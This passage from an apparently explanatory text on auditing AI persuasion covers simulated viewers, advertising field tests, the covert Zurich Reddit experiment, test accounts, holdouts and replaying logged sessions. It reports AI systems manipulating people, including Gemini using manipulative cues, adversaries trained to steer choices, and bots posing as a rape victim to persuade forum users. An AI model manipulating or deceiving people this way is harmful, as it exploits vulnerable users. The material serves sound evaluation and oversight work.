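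A bad simulated viewer can also make the worst case look too mild. In simulations, Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, found that a schedule designed for the right model of a player produced 64 percent target choices. One designed for the wrong model produced 53 percent, slightly less than the 55 percent from a simple schedule designed without any model. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on a textbook learning algorithm, it scored 73.4 percent against that algorithm but only 58.1 percent against the network fitted to human choices. A tester with the wrong simulated viewer could train a weak adversary, try it on people, and wrongly conclude that they are hard to steer.

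The gap between simulated and real people is larger in conversations. In addition to their human trials, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to language models that played participants with different levels of knowledge and resistance. When told to use manipulative cues, Gemini used them in 64.5 percent of its replies to simulated participants and 30.3 percent of its replies to real people. Without that instruction, the rates were 22.3 and 8.8 percent. The simulation correctly showed that manipulative cues were more common with the instruction, but both of its rates were more than double those with real people.

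The researchers think the likely reason is that synthetic participants behave differently from real ones. They also note that simulation let them prompt the persuader more aggressively than would have been acceptable with people. To measure how well simulated participants substitute for real ones, a tester should use the same prompts with both. Harsher prompts are useful in a separate test of what the model will do.

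### Can a language model play the viewer?

A network that predicts a choice between two squares can't respond to a sales pitch, so testers who simulate conversations usually use a language model to play a person. Williams and colleagues did this when training chatbots that learned to single out gullible users. Such a simulation is informative about people only if the model's answers change for roughly the same reasons that people change their minds.

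*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark replies that change it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips (Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 to 0.178).

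Some models were persuaded too easily and others too rarely, but their judgments were much closer to one another's than to people's. Using several models as simulated viewers therefore may not cancel out their errors. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. They also favored replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by new material. An adversary trained against such viewers might learn to cite experts and neglect fear, even though fear is the tactic that someone testing Ana's presenter most needs to find. The human labels are imperfect too, since a poster can change their mind without saying so, and people who post on this forum have invited others to argue with them.

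In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 British adults for their views on basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and initial opinion.

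Five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction in the average final opinion, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The models missed individuals' final opinions by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, and newer or larger models weren't always better. When the models had to make up the initial opinion, they failed to produce realistic changes. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

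The models' stated opinions also changed more often than people's but by smaller amounts, and most models gave too many neutral answers. This is a serious flaw in a search for worst cases, because if a pitch greatly changes a few viewers' opinions and leaves most unchanged, a simulation in which everyone's opinion changes slightly could get the average right and miss the few who are at risk. The models were poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing. Over a long conversation, such errors could build up as each wrong opinion became the starting point for the next turn, a problem the researchers call "simulation drift".

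Moore and colleagues used a simpler test that many simulated viewers would fail. They compared GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true, or that it was false. Two kinds of simulated person, both played by a language model, changed their beliefs more after the bare assertions than after GPT-5's arguments. In one case, belief stayed at about 3 out of 100 when GPT-5 argued but rose to 92 after the assertions.

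Mistakes like this can change which system looks most dangerous. In a comparison of six persuaders, the one that only made assertions ranked first with one of these simulated people, second with the other, and last with a third kind. The third kind used a Bayesian network, a map of how related beliefs depend on one another, to track the simulated person's opinions. A language model wrote that person's replies but didn't determine how much each argument changed their opinions.

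The Bayesian version also seemed more human to another language model, which rated it 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the two ordinary simulations. But in a pilot based on 76 people and one topic, all three simulations predicted real participants' beliefs about equally well, with errors of 0.143 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using another person with similar initial beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. People who start with the same beliefs can respond so differently that even a good simulation will often be wrong about an individual viewer.

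### Screening in simulation and confirming with people

These results support using simulated viewers to find tactics worth testing, but not to estimate how many people a tactic would influence. A tester of Ana's presenter should first collect people's reactions to ordinary, honest pitches and set some people's data aside. The simulated viewers should predict those people's responses better than a guess that nobody changes their mind. They should also keep their opinions when a presenter only repeats itself, and reproduce both the average and the spread of human responses. The tester should use at least two simulated viewers that work on different principles, such as one based on a language model and one based on a statistical model fitted to choices.

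The tester can then train an adversary against one simulated viewer and try the adversary on the others. A tactic that works on only one simulated viewer may depend on that model's quirks. Some tactics, such as frightening viewers who are in debt, would be unethical to try on people. The tester should keep these in simulation and report them as untested on people.

For the trial with people, the tester needs a harmless version of the sale. Viewers might choose between two recipe collections of equal value while the presenter tries to steer them to one. The computer would randomly assign them to the trained adversary, the same presenter with only a prompt, or a yoked control. Comparing the trained adversary with the prompted presenter would show what training added. The trial should also include a few tactics that did badly in simulation, because testing only the successful ones can reveal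 tactics that the simulation overrated but not those it underrated.

The leading tactic's result will be partly due to luck, as with static messages in a pilot, so the tester should test it again with new people and report the second result. If ten tactics each have a true effect of 3 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will average about 6 points.

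The gap between simulation and reality can be expressed as a ratio:

transfer ratio = effect in people / effect in simulation

For the square-choosing adversary, this ratio is (70 − 50)/(76.4 − 50), or 0.76. If Ana's presenter gained 18 points over its control in simulation and 6 with people, the ratio would be 0.33. The tester should report both effects with their confidence intervals, because the ratio for one task, adversary and simulated viewer may not apply to another. The tester should also state how many tactics and training runs the search covered, since 6 points is the largest effect it found and a longer search might find a larger one.

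## Measuring services already in use

A tester can start, stop and record Ana's presenter at will before launch, but afterwards only the seller can. Researchers can save a television commercial and study it years later, but Ana's session lasts a few minutes, nobody else sees the same one, and the seller may delete it when she closes the app.

Most personalized video advertising systems still choose each viewer's ad from a small set of videos that professionals made beforehand, according to *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An archive could hold every version of those ads. The paper proposes instead generating each ad when a viewer is about to see it, and refining it from one showing to the next using the viewer's feedback. An archive of such ads would need an entry for every showing, and researchers still couldn't tell from an entry which reaction had changed the ad.

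### Personalized advertisements in the field

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements*, tested generated video on the customers of an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. They randomly assigned 21,328 people to receive one of three ads on WhatsApp:

- an AI-generated video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador delivered a message based on the customer's purchase history
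- a personalized image with text
- a generic video that was the same for everyone

*Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that the personalized video's click rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalized image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's. The generic video's rate was therefore about 2.9 points higher than the personalized image's, which suggests that format mattered as well as personalization.

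The 6.5-point gain isn't comparable to the half-point that personalization added in the *Levers* experiments. Clicking takes almost no effort, and some people may have clicked because a video that greeted them by name was a novelty. Each customer received only one ad, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would last. The marketing team also controlled the scripts, and the video didn't respond to the person watching.

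*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) found no clear gain from tailoring ad text to its audience. The researchers used language models to write ads for a newspaper's travel article and ran them on Meta's platforms in the UK. They ran separate tests for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. In each test, one version had an image and no text, one had text for a general audience, and three had text tailored to the group in tone, theme, or which parts of the article it emphasized.

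None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly raised the share of people who liked, shared or otherwise engaged with the ad. Among women, 25 to 27 percent engaged with the tailored versions and 21 percent with the general text, but 26 percent engaged with the image alone. Adapting the tone significantly reduced engagement among older people. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the tests could easily have missed a gain of three or four percentage points.

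The researchers also showed the ads to 800 survey participants. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the general text, although it had done no better than the other versions with those groups on Meta. A seller or auditor who relied on such a survey could misjudge how an ad would perform.

### When an algorithm chooses the audience

The two experiments differ in how people were chosen to see each ad. In Kapoor and Kumar's experiment, the retailer sent its ads directly to customers whom the researchers had assigned at random. On Meta, El Fraihi and colleagues could split the audience at random, but an algorithm then selected who in each group saw the ad, favoring people it predicted would engage.

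That second choice can reverse a result. Suppose Ana's seller compares an ad about recipes with one about children's health, and the platform shows the health ad mostly to parents.

| | Recipe ad | Health ad |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who click | 20% | 18% |
| Other viewers who click | 5% | 4% |
| Parents as a share of the audience | 20% | 80% |
| All viewers who click | 8% | 15.2% |

The health ad does worse with both groups, yet its overall click rate is almost twice as high. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains why an advertiser usually can't correct for this. The platform may choose viewers using thousands of details about their behavior, but it reports results only for broad groups such as age and gender.

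Wording alone can change who sees an ad. In another part of their study, El Fraihi and colleagues ran the ads with no targeting except location in the UK. The image without text went to an audience that was 63 percent male. Adding text in a tone meant for women cut the male share to 54 percent. Text in a tone meant for people over 55 instead cut their share from 14 to 8 percent.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how much audiences differed in 181,890 comparisons of ads on Meta. They checked characteristics such as age, location and the platform's own numerical profile of each user, and in 22 percent of these checks the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, which gave them access to data that outsiders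 lack. The paper notes that advertisers may want a result that combines the effects of ad and audience, since it predicts how an ad will do in ordinary use.

Researchers disagree about whether an advertiser can prevent the imbalance. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when both ads had the same objectives, targeting, budgets, bidding and placement, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all these conditions. They found 17 more in a search over two years and ran one themselves. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of comments under social media posts, used a similar approach and had the platform maximize the number of people reached instead of engagement. Braun and Schwartz argue that advertisers can't switch off the algorithm's judgments of relevance, even during a test.

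For an adaptive presenter, the service can avoid the problem by letting the algorithm choose the viewer first, and only then randomly deciding whether that viewer gets the adaptive version. An outside advertiser can't normally do this.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark replies that change their minds. The people there didn't know they were in an experiment. The extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, says the researchers commented on 1,061 posts, which they had randomly assigned to three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and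 comments. In the third condition, a model trained on successful past comments wrote the replies.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted.

| Replies | Share that changed the author's view | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
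| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

Personalized and generic replies did about equally well, which is consistent with the small benefit of static tailoring in larger experiments. The comparison with human comments is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. They also discarded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the original 1,061.

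Some of the AI's success may have come from lies about who was writing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The abstract gives no separate results for replies that contained such claims.

The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members without asking permission and had broken the forum's rules. The researchers admitted breaking a rule against AI-generated comments, but said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Critics also warned of harm to the forum, since its members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning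 but judged the risks to be minimal and declined to block publication.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that an ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its recommendations were not legally binding. The researchers falsely told the AI that the users had consented. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the data.

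The abstract says forum members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers later disclosed. The order of events is unclear.

Researchers can study covert persuasion without recruiting people covertly. In their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues obtained participants' consent and told them that they might encounter persuasive information, but not when or on what subject. The warning may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users. But the researchers could survey them every week and respond to alerts about unsafe conversations, neither of which is possible with strangers on a forum.

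Some field tests without consent are easier to defend than others. El Fraihi and colleagues didn't tell people on Meta that AI had written the ads, but an ethics board had approved the study and the ads promoted a harmless article. A test of whether Ana's presenter frightens anxious parents is harder to defend because the researcher would expose people to the suspected harm without knowing who was at risk. Such a test needs the same consent and debriefing as a trial before launch, and accepting an app's terms of service isn't a substitute. A 2014 study that altered what more than 689,000 Facebook users saw in order to affect their emotions caused an uproar, although its defenders argued, according to Pursuit, that it complied with the company's data policy.

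### Test accounts

An auditor can learn something about a service without recruiting participants, by opening accounts and posing as different customers. This applies the paired-profile test for exploitation from the outside, to a finished product. Two accounts might differ only in whether the customer mentions a debt, or in whether the camera shows a calm or a worried actor.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent observers could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts giving different, more political answers to the same prompts. Their results show that this could be hard for an auditor who doesn't know which subject the chatbot is promoting. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations with people assigned to the covert persuader, so an auditor having similar conversations would need 87 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing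 it come up at least once. Asking the chatbot about its instructions might not help either, since one of the two models tested kept them confidential.

A new account also has no history, so a week of testing will miss any change the presenter makes only after several months of learning a customer's habits. A company could also recognize test accounts and show them a milder version. Even a clear difference between accounts doesn't show how many real customers get each treatment or how they respond.

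### Recordings from real viewers

Real viewers can record their screens and donate the recordings, providing data that test accounts can't. Coders can then check the recordings for manipulative cues, as they would in a trial. In the EU, people can also ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which might include the labels its software gave them. If donors also complete questionnaires about debt or anxiety, researchers can check whether vulnerable people receive different material.

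People who volunteer for a study may differ from those who don't. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled. Of the 3,160 people they randomized, 61 percent had voted in 2022, compared with 45.5 percent of those invited. Donors to an audit of sales tactics might be unusually suspicious of companies, and people ashamed of a bad purchase might not take part. The rate of fear appeals among donors is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among all customers.

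Donated recordings also show only what happened. If Ana heard the obesity statistic and subscribed, her recording can't show whether the presenter would have said it to a calmer viewer, or whether she would have subscribed without hearing it. The sensor readings are missing too, unless the service provides them.

### Holdouts run by the service

Only a randomized comparison can show how much a service changes what its users do. In a holdout, the company randomly withholds a feature from a small share of users and compares their later behavior with everyone else's.

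Meta's holdout tests for advertising show how to keep the groups comparable. Both groups go through the same auction. When the campaign's ad wins a slot for someone in the holdout group, the system removes it just before display and shows the next-best ad. The company then compares everyone in the two groups, including people who never saw the campaign. In 3,204 such tests, Burtch and colleagues found that only 0.16 percent of the differences in user characteristics between the groups exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation.

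A similar test of Ana's presenter should keep the presenter but stop it from responding to the viewer's actual reactions, for example by giving it a sham signal. Removing the presenter would measure its whole effect, including the effect of useful information. Suppose a million people use the app and the company gives 2 percent of them the version that doesn't adapt. If about 10 percent of users subscribe, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 percentage points in the subscription rate due to adaptation. The company could also compare the two groups' cancellations and refunds months later.

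A holdout can understate the effect on people who encounter the feature. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retail experiment in which only about 40 percent of the treatment group received AI-generated messages. Sales across the whole group rose by 1.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. If chance determined who received the messages, dividing by 0.4 gives a 4 percent increase for those who did. This adjustment would be wrong for Ana's presenter if it adapted mostly to worried viewers, who may differ from others in how much they buy.

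If the presenter learns from past sales, what it learned from other viewers also affects the holdout group. The comparison then measures the effect of adapting within a session, but not the effect of learning across viewers. To measure that too, the company would have to keep an older version of the model running for another group.

Outsiders have to trust the company's account unless they can inspect the test. An independent auditor could approve the outcome measures and analysis plan before the holdout starts, and receive the data directly. Otherwise, the company could report sales and leave out refunds. Analyzing behavior logs without a holdout, as in the "attractor inversion" proposal, would give weaker evidence.

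### Replaying logged sessions

An auditor with access to the model and its logs can test whether a particular reaction changed what a viewer saw. To check whether Ana's frown triggered the obesity statistic, the auditor gives the model everything it had received up to that moment and generates its next line 100 times. The auditor then replaces the frown with Ana's neutral expression from a minute earlier and generates the line another 100 times. If the statistic appears 70 times with the frown and 20 times without it, the frown raised the probability by about 50 percentage points.

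An auditor who runs each version only once might mistake ordinary variation for a response to the frown. The auditor can also remove the camera signal, but a network that normally receives video may produce unusual output without it. Comparing that output with the output from a plausible replacement video helps detect this problem.

Replay requires a detailed log.

| Log field | What to keep | Why replay needs it |
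|---|---|---|
| Signals received | The viewer's words and sensor data, with exact times | The auditor removes or replaces these |
| Instructions | The full prompt, the viewer's profile and any memory of earlier sessions | A missing instruction can change how the model uses a signal |
| Objective | The goal or scoring rule, such as completed sales | The auditor needs it to repeat the choice between replies |
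| Candidate outputs | Every reply the system considered, with its score | A system may generate a mild reply and reject it |
| Output shown | The words, sound and pictures that reached the viewer | Filters can alter a reply after the model generates it |
| Model version | The exact model, software and settings | An updated model may respond differently |

Existing systems show why measurement should cover both the candidate outputs and the final one. The Zurich system generated 16 replies and posted one, so much of its persuasiveness may have come from the selection. On Velez and colleagues' platform, a second model checked whether each mention of basic income seemed natural. If it rated a mention in a reply's closing paragraph as forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it, so a log of the original replies would have overstated how much persuasion users received.

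Such a log is a risk to viewers because it may contain video of their faces and guesses about their emotions. The company could keep complete logs for only a random sample of sessions, delete them after a fixed period, and let auditors run replays on its own computers. Auditors could check that the logs are accurate by recording a few sessions through test accounts and comparing the recordings with the company's logs.

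Replay cannot show how Ana would have reacted to a different line. The log records her reaction to the obesity statistic, so if the replayed presenter talks about recipes instead, continuing the session would require a simulated viewer, which would introduce its own errors. The auditor can therefore change one step of a session and see the next output, but can't reconstruct the rest of the conversation or determine whether the sale would still have happened.

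Velez and colleagues used replay to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most opportunities to argue about basic income. They applied the persuasive instructions to participants' conversations from before the experiment and counted how often the subject came up. The third of participants with the highest predictions later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third. Replay therefore predicted the chatbot's behavior fairly well, but participants with higher predictions were no more persuaded.

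Replays can mispredict even the chatbot's own behavior. In replays of 100 opening messages, the chatbot brought up basic income 30 percent of the time when told to argue for it and 23 percent when told to argue against it. The gap was proportionally wider in live use, where people averaged 3.0 conversations in which the supportive version raised the topic and 1.8 in which the opposed version did. The replays were short, while real conversations gave the two versions more chances to diverge.

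### What researchers can demand under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines, but only those that the European Commission has designated as very large. These generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers can ask these services directly for data already public on them, such as posts that anyone can read. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. A private session with a generated presenter isn't public, so researchers couldn't get data from it this way.

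For other data, a researcher at a research organization applies to a national regulator, and the company must provide access if the regulator approves the request. The research must help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what the company does about them. Those risks include harm to elections, public health, children, mental wellbeing and consumer protection, so a study of manipulative selling could qualify. The Commission's detailed rules, adopted in July 2025, give examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, data used to personalize recommendations, and A/B test results. A designated platform could therefore have to hand over much of the data that replay needs, along with the results of any holdouts it has run.

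Article 40 lets researchers request existing data but not order a new experiment. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if providing access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A company that deletes its session records would have little to provide, and one that keeps them might object to revealing its system's instructions and scoring rules. Regulators have broader powers and can also require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

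Article 40 doesn't exclude AI-generated material, so whether it applies depends mainly on the service. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A private chat or video call with a generated character doesn't clearly fit that definition. A chatbot that searches the web could count as a search engine, although it may be unclear whether researchers could then obtain conversations that involved no search. Researchers have the strongest case for access when a generated presenter is built into a designated social network, video platform or marketplace, where it could contribute to the risks the platform has to assess.

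Ana's presenter runs in a seller's own app with far fewer than 45 million users, so Article 40 would give researchers no right to its logs. They would also need the seller's cooperation to run a holdout or a replay. If the seller refused, they could still use test accounts and ask customers like Ana to donate recordings.
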